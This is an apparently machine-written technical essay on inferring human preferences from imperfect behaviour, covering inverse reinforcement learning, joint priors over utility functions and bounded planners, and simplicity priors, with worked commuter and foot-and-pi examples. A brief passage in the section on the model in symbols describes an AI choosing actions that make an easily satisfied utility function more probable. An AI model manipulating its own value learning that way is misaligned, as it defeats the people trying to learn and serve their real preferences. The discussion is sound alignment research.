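# Inferring human utility functions with a joint prior over goals and bounded optimisation algorithms

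## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all practise preference inference, which means working out what people want by watching what they do. This is difficult because people forget things, hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, so their behaviour doesn't reliably show what they want. One proposal is to model a person as a limited optimiser, who pursues goals with an imperfect algorithm. This method assigns a prior probability to every candidate set of goals and every candidate algorithm, then updates these probabilities based on what the person does.

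Inferring what people want from their behaviour matters for AI because nobody knows how to write human goals down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell argues that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of specifying a machine's objectives completely and correctly. He proposes that the machine start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. Daniel Dewey made a similar proposal in 2011. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry, he suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given the history so far, instead of a single one fixed in advance.

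### Definitions

Most of the examples involve the same commuter. Every weekday she drives to work, either by the motorway, which takes 25 minutes, or by a river road, which takes 35 and has the better view.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for histories the person wants more. A year of short drives might get 10 and a year of slow, pretty drives 6. A *reward function* defines utility step by step. It assigns a number to each state and action, such as −1 for each minute of driving, and the utility of a history is the sum of these numbers over time. Researchers often reduce later rewards by a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the total is $\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at time $t$.

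A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation, such as "motorway, unless the radio reports an accident". A *planner* is the algorithm that turns a utility function and observations into actions, including any errors. One planner might be "work out which road serves you better and take it", and a worse one might be "take the road you took in your first week". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the planner as a function $p$ from reward functions to policies. They call a planner and a reward function $R$ *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ when $p(R)=\pi$, meaning that together they produce exactly that behaviour.

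The remaining terms come from probability. A *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence: perhaps 0.7 that the commuter wants speed and 0.3 that she wants the view. A *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose she takes the road that suits her better on nine mornings in ten. A morning on the river road then has likelihood 0.9 if she wants the view and 0.1 if she wants speed. The *posterior* is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, and after that single morning it stands at $0.27/(0.27+0.07)$, or about 0.79, for the view. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, apply the same rule to a whole description $\theta$ of a person, which bundles a utility function with beliefs and biases:

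$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $a_{0:T}$ is the observed sequence of actions.

There are no statistics on how common each utility function is, so the prior needs another basis, and one candidate is simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a low $K$ because a one-line loop prints it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ close to a million. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. $K$ depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference in $K$ stays within a bound that is the same for every object, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this bound can be arbitrarily large.

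### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract the reward function from a record of optimal behaviour in a given environment (a set of states, the available actions, and the probability of each next state). They noted that the answer is not unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial rewards fit the same behaviour. They proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point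 out that the ambiguity persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data alone does not remove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for having a machine infer a reward function rather than simply copy what people do. A reward function is usually much shorter than the policy it generates, it carries over to new environments, and it leaves room to outperform the person. Economists arrived at the same idea independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so there is hardly any data on how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Economists could estimate what car buyers want and use that to compute what buyers would do at untried tax rates. The largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know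 of is a Google Maps project, whose engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The inference above assumes that people choose well. If the commuter takes the river road five mornings in a row, the posterior for "wants the view" rises above 0.9999 under the numbers above. But suppose she actually wants to get to work early. She learned the river road in her first week and has driven it ever since, without ever timing the alternative. The inference would then mistake her error for a preference, and a machine that acted on it would keep sending her along the river road permanently.

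Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model that attributes the smoking to a desire to smoke may predict the next cigarette very well and still miss what the smoker values. In practice, researchers replace the assumption of perfect rationality with one of noisy rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely. This accounts for occasional mistakes, but a habit or an addiction biases behaviour in the same direction every day, so no amount of observation averages it out.

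The natural repair is to allow for more than one planner. Suppose that one commuter in five runs on habit, whatever she wants, and that habit would put this one on the river road nine mornings in ten. After five mornings by the river, the probability that she wants speed is 0.32. After five hundred such mornings it is still 0.32, because habit and love of the view predict the same drives. Had the prior said one commuter in two, the figure would be 0.54 and the best guess would flip. Armstrong and Mindermann express the general point as a formula. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

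$$P(\pi \mid R)=\sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and it is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior on planners.

### The easy goal inference problem

The problem would remain even if the observer had more data than five hundred mornings on the same two roads, and could see how the commuter reacts to a stopwatch, a new job or a flood. In a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano grants the observer unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The observer has no behaviour left to predict, and the standard for success is about as lenient as one could make it. Christiano nonetheless judged the general case to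 be wide open, and thought it would stay very tough even for a human in a simple toy universe.

The assumed data is extravagant, since Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, explains that it includes what a person would do in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of their life so far. A reader objected that someone with different memories would be a different person with different values, so the data would mix the values of many people. Shah replied that one could start from the person as they are now and vary only what comes next, but he conceded that if new experiences change values that deeply, any scheme in which an AI maximises a human utility function is in trouble.

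The full table doesn't settle the commuter's case by itself. It contains an entry for what she does after somebody shows her that the motorway is ten minutes faster. If she switches, concluding that the river road was a mistake requires assuming that she chooses better after hearing the fact than before. That is plausible for travel times but much less so for a skilled advertisement, which also changes what people do, and the table records both reactions in the same format. A related suggestion in the discussion of Shah's post was to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah answered that this is already a theory of human error, in which anything people do may be mistaken except those statements. He thought it better than most such theories and possibly good enough, though it could still be wrong.

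### Why better prediction only yields imitation

Making models more accurate, the usual way to make progress in machine learning, stops helping here. A perfect predictor of the commuter outputs whatever she would do, including taking the river road, and Christiano concludes that perfect accuracy gets us as far as mimicking the human and no further. Two hypotheses that imply the same policy score the same on every possible test of prediction, even if one explains her choice by her love of the view and the other by her never having checked other routes.

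Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model trained on several experts cannot earn a higher expected reward than the best of them if, for each situation, the training data contain the choice of an expert drawn at random and the model fits the data perfectly. The model's choices then follow the average of the experts' probability distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest.

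Zhang and colleagues then show how a model can beat the experts anyway. They trained models on Lichess chess games, using only players below a rating ceiling, and had the models play at a low "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the model's most likely move. Models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The method works like a majority vote among the players, which helps when they agree on good moves but make different mistakes. The extra strength came from treating rare moves as errors, not from predicting moves more accurately, and the simplest theorem they prove about the method concerns an expert whose mistakes are uniformly random. If most players shared a mistake, the model would repeat it. The model with a ceiling of 1500 failed to surpass that rating, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

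An AI that is meant to do better than the person it learns from needs a model of that person's errors, because the error model determines which parts of the person's policy the AI should keep and which it should discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes shaped by evolution, and he thinks that describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is unlikely to be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. The usual training methods cannot find the error model either, because they reward accurate prediction, and a system can predict a decision accurately without distinguishing the good part of it from the error. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising might also turn out to be reproductive success, which is not the goal people want the AI to infer.

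### Complete utility functions and narrow tasks

How much of this matters depends on what the inferred preferences are for. Shah uses "ambitious value learning" to mean learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI can maximise it and do better than people could themselves. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, describes how such an AI could keep pursuing a person's goals after their death or, after humanity was gone, rebuild the kind of civilisation humanity would have wanted. A narrow learner infers, for example, that someone is trying to book an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It corrects what the person would recognise as errors and otherwise leaves their plans alone.

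Narrow inference already works where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Christiano gives driving from one place to another as an example, and the Google Maps project supports this. He does not expect the same methods to work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. The ambitious version has to cover such cases and stranger ones, including questions of population ethics on which people's answers are uncertain and often inconsistent. He suspects that for many of these cases there is no unified fact about what a person wants.

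Christiano nonetheless thinks that safety researchers have dismissed the narrow version too quickly. People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they deploy, and he argues that a machine could learn and serve those goals without any theory of ultimate ends. It might also help people deliberate about what they want, which is the route he prefers. But a sufficiently capable machine will be able to make long-range plans that no human would have thought of, and correcting recognisable human slips gives it little guidance about such plans. A joint prior over utility functions and planners attempts the ambitious version, so it needs an account of human error that holds well beyond everyday behaviour such as commuting.

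## A joint prior over utilities and planners

Many human mistakes, from company strategy to commuting, happen because people cannot work out the best choice in the time they have. A commenter on Christiano's post about the easy goal inference problem proposed that an AI account for such mistakes by modelling a person as an agent that pursues an unknown utility function as well as its computing power allows. The commenter's example was AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that searches for the best plan within fixed limits on running time and program length.

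The commenter illustrated the idea with two choices. In the first, a person could shoot their own foot off but doesn't, and the AI concludes that they value having feet. In the second, the same person must say whether the N-th digit of pi is even, for some large N, or lose the foot, and they answer incorrectly. An AI that assumes people always choose optimally must conclude that people want to lose a foot when asked a maths question, while an AI that allows for limited computation can conclude that the question was too hard. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, makes the same point about larger ambitions. A superintelligent observer should not infer that people have no interest in calculating the zeros of the Riemann zeta function or curing cancer just because they cannot do it.

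The commenter points out that, on this model, people get easy enough ethical problems right and have no idea about hard enough ones. The AI should therefore learn what someone values mainly from decisions they found easy, but which decisions are easy depends on the planner. Someone who helps a neighbour and ignores a distant famine may care little about strangers, or may find it hard to think about a million of them at once.

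### The model in symbols

The commenter then wrote the idea out formally, with a warning that it was only a rough pointer. Let $W$ be the set of possible worlds and $U$ the set of utility functions. Let $O$ be the set of things the person might observe and $A$ the set of things the person might do. A planner $c$ is then a function:

$$c: U\times O\to A$$

$C$ is the set of planners that the AI considers possible. It might include AIXI-tl with various limits and existing deep reinforcement learning systems. The AI has its own observations $O^*$ and actions $A^*$. Its prior $\Pi$ assigns a probability to every combination $(o,a,c,u,w,o^*,a^*)$, where $w$ stands for the rest of the world. In the commuter's case, one combination is that the radio reports an accident ($o$), she takes the river road ($a$), she always picks the road with the shorter expected time ($c$), she wants speed ($u$), the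 motorway really is blocked ($w$), the AI sees where her car is ($o^*$), and the AI reserves her a parking space ($a^*$).

The definition of a planner constrains this prior, since any combination in which $a\neq c(u,o)$ must have probability zero. Taken strictly, the definition also rules out guessing, because a function always returns the same action for the same inputs. The commenter asks elsewhere for "stochastic" planners, so it is better to let $c$ return a probability for each action. A prior that favours fast planners has to range over programs rather than functions, because a function has no running time and two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

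When the AI observes $o'$, it discards every combination that conflicts with $o'$ and rescales the rest. This gives a posterior on utility functions, and the AI uses it to calculate a posterior-weighted utility for each world:

$$\bar u(w)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid o')\,u(w)$$

The commenter has the AI choose the action $a^*$ that maximises $\sum_w \bar u(w)\,P(w)$. As it stands this rule cannot select anything, because $a^*$ does not appear in the sum and every action gets the same score. The probability of each world has to depend on what the AI does, so the AI should instead maximise

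$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid o',a^*)\,\bar u(w).$$

After this repair, it is unclear whether the weights inside $\bar u$ may also depend on $a^*$. The notation allows it, since $\Pi$ covers utility functions and AI actions jointly. If they do, the AI can score well by choosing an action that makes an easily satisfied utility function more probable. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents whose existing values can make them more likely to manipulate the learning of new ones. He reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, as this one does, but cautions that this class may be too restrictive.

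A natural safeguard for the commenter's model is to require that $P(u\mid o',a^*)=P(u\mid o')$, so that the AI's choice of action is not evidence about what the person wants. The AI can still run experiments, because an action may lead to an informative observation. But whichever action it takes, the later probability of each utility function, averaged over everything it might observe, equals the present one, so it cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. The requirement assumes that the AI cannot change what the person wants, which is doubtful for a system that constantly talks to people.

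### Why the likelihood needs a prior on planners

Suppose that the prior treats a person's utility function and planner as independent. If $D$ is the record of what the person saw and did, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(u,c\mid D)\propto P(u)\,P(c)\,P(D\mid u,c).$$

Independence is a simplification (someone who loves chess probably also plans better at chess), but it makes the structure easy to see. To find the probability of a utility function alone, the AI sums over planners:

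$$P(u\mid D)\propto P(u)\sum_{c}P(c)\,P(D\mid u,c)$$

The sum on the right is the likelihood $P(D\mid u)$, which is undefined without $P(c)$. If the person wants to keep the foot, the probability that they decline to shoot it off and then get the digit of pi wrong depends on their planner. It is 0 if they compute everything exactly, and 1/2 if they handle easy choices correctly and guess on hard ones. The likelihood can therefore be any number from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the prior divides its weight between these two planners.

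In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) arrive at nearly the same structure from statistical decision theory. They put a prior $\xi$ on reward functions and, for each reward function, a second prior $\psi$ on the policies a person with that reward function might follow. They prove that the likelihood of the observed actions given a reward function is an average over policies, weighted by $\psi$. An earlier Bayesian method by Ramachandran and Amir connected rewards to behaviour with a fixed exponential formula instead of a prior on policies. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call that choice ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the method.

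A prior on planners always determines $\psi$, because the probability of a policy given a reward function is the total probability of the planners that map that reward function to that policy. The reverse does not hold, since $\psi$ gives the policy probabilities for each reward function separately, while a planner is a single rule that assigns a policy to every reward function. This is an advantage of planners, because what the AI learns about planning from one person can carry over to someone with different goals.

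### The foot example in numbers

A small version of the example needs only three utility functions and three planners. The commenter gave no probabilities, so the ones here are illustrative. The person may want to keep the foot (prior probability 0.49), want to lose it (0.49), or want to lose it only when asked a maths question (0.02). An exact planner (0.49) always finds the better option. A bounded planner (0.50) finds it when the choice is easy and guesses between the two answers when the question is hard. A perverse planner (0.01) picks the worse option when the choice is easy and also guesses when the question is hard, because it cannot work out which answer is worse.

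The person declines to shoot the foot off and then gets the digit of pi wrong. Each utility-planner pair gives this record the following likelihood:

| Utility function | Exact (0.49) | Bounded (0.50) | Perverse (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the foot (0.49) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Lose the foot (0.49) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lose it only when asked maths (0.02) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Multiplying each entry by its two priors and adding along the rows gives 0.1225 for keeping the foot, 0.00245 for losing it and 0.0148 for losing it only when asked a maths question. After rescaling, the posteriors are about 0.877, 0.018 and 0.106. The AI now assigns a fairly high probability to the person wanting to keep the foot and having found the question too hard.

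This is enough for the AI to do better than an imitator, which would guess as the person does. Suppose the AI can calculate the digit, another such question is coming, and each utility function gives 1 to the outcome it favours and 0 to the other. Giving the person the right answer then has a posterior-weighted utility of 0.877, against 0.123 for giving the wrong one.

The person answers another hard question without help and gets it right. This eliminates the pair of an exact planner and a wish to lose the foot only when asked maths, since a person with that planner and wish would have answered wrongly on purpose. The posteriors move to about 0.943 for keeping the foot, 0.019 for losing it and 0.038 for losing it only when asked maths. Further hard questions do not change these posteriors, because the person would guess on them under every remaining pair.

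An easy maths question does help. Suppose the person is asked whether 4 is even, with the foot again at stake, and answers correctly. A bounded planner that wanted to lose the foot when asked maths would have answered incorrectly, so the probability of that hypothesis drops to zero. The probability that the person wants to keep the foot rises to about 0.98, and the probability that they want to lose it remains at about 0.02.

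More observations of behaviour cannot remove that last 2 per cent, because a perverse planner that wants to lose the foot behaves exactly like a bounded planner that wants to keep it. Both keep the foot when the choice is easy and guess when it is hard. The odds that the person wants to keep the foot rather than lose it therefore stay at 50 to 1. These odds come entirely from the prior on planners, which gave the bounded planner 0.50 and the perverse planner 0.01. The prior on utility functions doesn't affect them because it gave each wish 0.49, and the behaviour doesn't affect them because both pairs predict it equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that some planner paired with exactly the opposite reward function also fits the observed behaviour.

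With those two priors swapped, the same two observations would give "wants to lose the foot" a posterior of about 0.91, and the AI would supply the wrong digit. It seems reasonable to call a planner that reliably picks the worse of two easy options improbable. But the person's choices don't support that judgement, so whoever writes the prior has to base it on something else.

Leaving a planner out of the prior can be worse than giving it the wrong weight. An AI that considers only the exact planner becomes certain, after the first wrong answer, that the person wants to lose the foot when asked maths questions. If the person then gets a hard question right, every remaining hypothesis gives that answer probability zero, and updating by Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero.

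The commenter also gave a formula for the case in which the AI knows the person's whole policy $a(o)$:

$$u_h(w)=\sum_{o,c,u}\Pi(o,a(o),c,u)\,u(w)$$

This adds probabilities over everything the person could have seen. A working version of the model needs to multiply the likelihoods of separate observations, as Bayesian updating does, and the difference is large. If the easy choice and the first hard question are separate, equally likely observations, adding gives posteriors of about 0.60 for keeping the foot, 0.36 for losing it and 0.03 for losing it only when asked maths. An exact planner that wants to lose the foot would have shot it off at the first opportunity, but adding still counts the wrong maths answer in its favour.

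### Noise instead of limited computation

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis turned their framework into working algorithms by restricting the policies to noisy rationality:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\eta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At $\eta=0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\eta$ is large the person almost always takes the best one. A prior on $\eta$ serves as the prior on planners. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers.

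Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's basic algorithm draws a reward function and a value of $\eta$ from the priors, computes the policy they imply, and compares how well the new and current candidates predict the observed actions. It moves to the new candidate if that candidate predicts better, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the new candidate's likelihood divided by the current one's. Over a long run, the share of time it spends on each candidate approximates the posterior. In their experiments, the method recovered preferences accurately even from agents that acted suboptimally, and it produced policies that served those preferences significantly better than the agents' own. They do, however, assume that the observed agent acts nearly optimally.

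The foot example shows the problem with this restriction. $Q^*$ already takes the correct digit of pi into account, so hard and easy questions both reduce to a choice between keeping the foot and losing it. Suppose the person makes ten easy choices and keeps the foot each time, then gets five out of ten hard questions right. If they want to keep the foot throughout, the best-fitting $\eta$ gives a 0.75 probability of keeping it on either kind of question, and the likelihood of these choices is $0.75^{15}\times0.25^{5}$, or about 0.000013. If they instead stop caring about the foot during maths and otherwise choose without noise, the likelihood is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. This is 75 times higher, and the gap widens with more questions of both kinds.

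Assuming noisy rationality leads to a milder form of the same error as assuming perfect choice, because it treats difficulty as a lack of interest. A bounded planner that wants to keep the foot throughout predicts this record exactly as well as the rival does, so the matter stays open, and an easy maths question could settle it.

### The "magic" in the prior

The commenter conceded that much of the "magic" in the proposal happens inside $\Pi$, and hoped to find a prior that favours simplicity in each term and favours fast, approximately correct planners over slow or thoroughly defective ones. Another commenter agreed that the AI should model a person as some kind of bounded agent, but replied that the question is how, and that "removing that magic is the open problem". The second commenter was pessimistic about solving it, and preferred to define what someone values by letting the person's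 policy guide a process of deliberation rather than by extracting a utility function hidden in their behaviour.

All Bayesian inference starts from a prior, and evidence usually corrects a bad one, so depending on a prior is not in itself a defect. In the foot example, the 0.02 prior on wanting to lose the foot only when asked maths stopped mattering after one easy maths question, but the 50 to 1 ratio between the bounded and perverse planners will always matter. The reply is strongest against this second kind of dependence, because the AI could watch the person for a lifetime without finding out that the ratio was wrong.

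People regularly infer one another's goals, so they presumably have workable assumptions about how others plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* compares this task to vision, in which the brain reconstructs a scene from an image that many different scenes could have produced. Inferring goals from actions likewise requires strong prior knowledge about other minds and a search through many possible explanations. In three experiments, people watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged the agents' goals, and models of approximately rational inference predicted their judgements. This is encouraging for attempts to write down such a prior, but the experiments compared the models with observers' judgements, which could agree because the observers share a false assumption.

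Some desires may leave no evidence in behaviour, whatever prior is used. Another reader of Christiano's post imagined an agent with two desires, one of which has no connection to its actions. A planner that ignores this desire predicts the same behaviour however strong the desire is, so under that planner the posterior over the desire's strength always equals the prior. The reader suggested looking at the structure of the brain instead.

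Another comment proposed that limited computation could also explain inconsistent choices. When somebody decides today that they will want X next week but then chooses Y, the commenter suggested, the earlier choice may reflect the computational difficulty of working out what their future self will want. The AI can then keep a single utility function and attribute the inconsistency to the planner. But suppose a smoker resolves on Monday to skip Tuesday's cigarette and then smokes it. On this reading, the resolution was the mistake and the cigarette was the real preference. A smoker who wants to quit would say the opposite, and that view fits a different bounded planner, one that foresees Tuesday accurately but cannot resist a craving when it comes. Both planners are bounded and fit the behaviour on both days, so a prior that merely favours bounded planners does not distinguish between them.

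## Utility functions: prior weights and averaging

A joint prior needs a probability for every utility function as well as for every planner. After the AI updates on the evidence, several utility functions usually remain possible, and it has to combine them into one plan.

### What the prior ranges over

*Value learners & wireheading* explains how Dewey's agent, with its weighted pool of utility functions $U$, chooses what to do. It considers every possible future history $h$ of its own observations and actions, and scores each action $a$ by

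$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The example there is a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.6 to the customer wanting it at home and 0.4 to the customer wanting it at work, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to the house scores 0.6. Checking the customer's calendar first scores nearly 1, because the formula uses the probabilities at the end of each history, when the drone knows where the customer wants the sandwich. The agent therefore has a reason to find out what people want before acting.

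The same feature opens the way to the manipulation problem described earlier, which an "indifferent" agent designed by Armstrong avoids entirely.

Dewey's utility functions assign numbers to the agent's history, while the functions in the commenter's model assign them to whole worlds. Only a function of worlds can give different numbers to a delivered sandwich and a convincing photograph of one. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assigns numbers to something smaller than a world. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give each state of the environment one number and ignore the action taken there, because the data usually contain little information about the value of actions. If the commuter's world has four states (home, motorway, river road and office), a reward function is a list of four numbers, and the prior is a probability distribution over such lists.

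### Priors that researchers have used

Ramachandran and Amir recommend choosing the prior to suit the problem. If nothing else is known about the problem, they draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution centred on zero. The Laplacian has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it gives more probability to reward functions with many values close to zero and a few large ones.

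For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward range. But their formula is symmetric, so high and low rewards are equally likely in every state. A Beta distribution weighted toward low rewards would match their description better.

They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. It did this despite assuming a uniform prior when the true rewards came from a Gaussian one, so a moderately wrong prior on rewards did little harm here. Both experts were nearly optimal, though, which made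 their behaviour unusually informative.

A better prior still helped. In a set of adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon for treasure, and neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. (Once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked.) Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

$$P(R)\propto \exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

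The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. With the signs as printed, $J$ must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. The Ising prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uninformed priors.

Methods with no explicit prior often have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. Choi and Kim (2011) show that most earlier algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning also amount to picking the most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the tallest may not represent the rest.

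Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the approach to several people or several tasks at once. Their structured priors express how closely related the tasks or the people's policies are. They also introduce a prior on how close to optimal a policy is, which they find more natural to specify. That may well be true for a skilled driver, but guessing how well a person is doing at choosing a career already involves guessing what they want.

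*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a human's values from their behaviour, on the grounds that these values are too complex to formalise by hand. It cites Solomonoff's theory of induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that produce them, and Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also takes running time into account.

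### Simple goals and complex values

A simplicity prior appears to conflict with the view that human values are complicated. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states this view in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, claiming that the goals we want AIs to have lack a short description and that any simple goal proposed as sufficient for an AI is almost certainly wrong. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* adds the thesis that value is fragile, so losing a small part of it could be disastrous, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. For example, a future that kept every human value except novelty might consist of people reliving one optimal experience for ever.

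Suppose one utility function counts only good experiences, and another also counts novelty and takes 20 more bits to describe. A simplicity prior favours the shorter one by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. Suppose also that someone keeps turning down repeats of their favourite experience. If each refusal has probability 1 under the longer function and 1/2 under the shorter one, each refusal doubles the odds in favour of the longer function. Twenty refusals bring the odds to about even, and thirty make the longer function about a thousand times more probable than the shorter one. People get bored often enough for an observer to collect this evidence quickly.

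The thesis is compatible with the prior because it is about simple utility functions as a group, while the prior weights them individually. Suppose designers think there is only a 1 per cent chance that human values fit into fewer than 1,000 bits. Fewer than $2^{1000}$ functions have descriptions that short, so on average each gets more than $2^{-1007}$. The other 99 per cent is spread over vastly more functions, and a typical one with a million-bit description gets roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Each simple function still deserves more weight than each complex one, even though the designers are nearly sure that human values are complex. The plain $2^{-K}$ prior does not express that near-certainty, but designers could adjust it to give long descriptions more weight as a group.

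Another way to reconcile the two is to use several simple functions instead of one that explains everything. Michini and How observe in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that looking for a single reward function means searching a huge space of complex candidates. If the algorithm divides the observations into smaller groups, a much simpler reward function can explain each group. A commuter who drives to a bakery and then to the office could have two simple goals. But an AI that makes its own plans also needs to know when each goal applies and how much each matters relative to the others, and that information can be complex too.

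The prior does the most harm where behaviour provides no evidence. If a value matters only in circumstances that nobody has yet met, no observed behaviour can make up for its 20 extra bits. The AI therefore keeps favouring the shorter utility function by a million to one, and the fragility thesis implies that leaving out the value could be very harmful.

### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. People care about far more than they ever get to show. He wants no scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had the chance to run away from one. Statistics from other people help with some predictions, such as which songs a Spotify listener will like, but they can't help with events that have never happened. The problem also grows with an AI's abilities, since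 a more capable system affects more kinds of outcome.

His solution is that people want most things because of their effects on other things, so an AI can infer some values from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that this person would object to a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and almost everybody wants to be healthy. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

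$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself and $\text{Impact}(o,x)$ is the expected value from $x$ if $o$ happens minus the expected value from $x$ if it doesn't. The person's own beliefs supply the probabilities.

In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The vaccine is then worth $-4-(-10)=6$ to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An inverse reinforcement learner that watches her get vaccinated may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding, and miss that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx attributes this error to plain utility functions, which rank both outcomes but do not represent that she wants to be vaccinated in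 order to avoid flu.

This structure suggests that a simplicity prior should penalise the length of $r$ rather than that of a table with the value of every outcome. The table would be enormous, but a short $r$ and a compact model of the world could generate it. In the joint model, $r$ belongs to the utility function, and Miriam's beliefs about vaccines belong to the planner, which can contain false beliefs.

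de Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, but his argument leaves open how long $r$ is. He cites neuroscience studies in which the brain appears to compute expected value in a common currency. A common currency shows that the brain can compare burgers with freedom of speech. It doesn't show that a few basic values underlie both.

His observation that people predict one another's values easily has a similar gap. A human can predict how a stranger feels about scorpions by consulting their own feelings, but an AI that lacks those feelings would need an explicit description of them. *Complexity of value* argues that finding the truth has a simple core, so a system that gets many kinds of factual question right will probably get new kinds right too. It argues that value instead has many independent "gears", so an AI that behaves well on three problems may go wrong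 on a very different fourth.

The scorpion is an easy case because health, comfort and survival all count against it. Large catastrophes are easy for the same reason, and de Font-Reaulx is probably right that a capable AI could infer that people would hate them. The method helps less when basic values conflict, or when something new matters for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx also does not say what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief, such as when somebody values smoking because they think it is harmless.

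### Why averaging needs a common scale

Once the AI has a posterior over utility functions, the commenter's model tells it to maximise their average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this is the best policy under uncertainty if the AI learns nothing more while it acts. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$, the total expected reward is linear in the rewards:

$$V^\pi(s,R)=w(s,\pi)\cdot R$$

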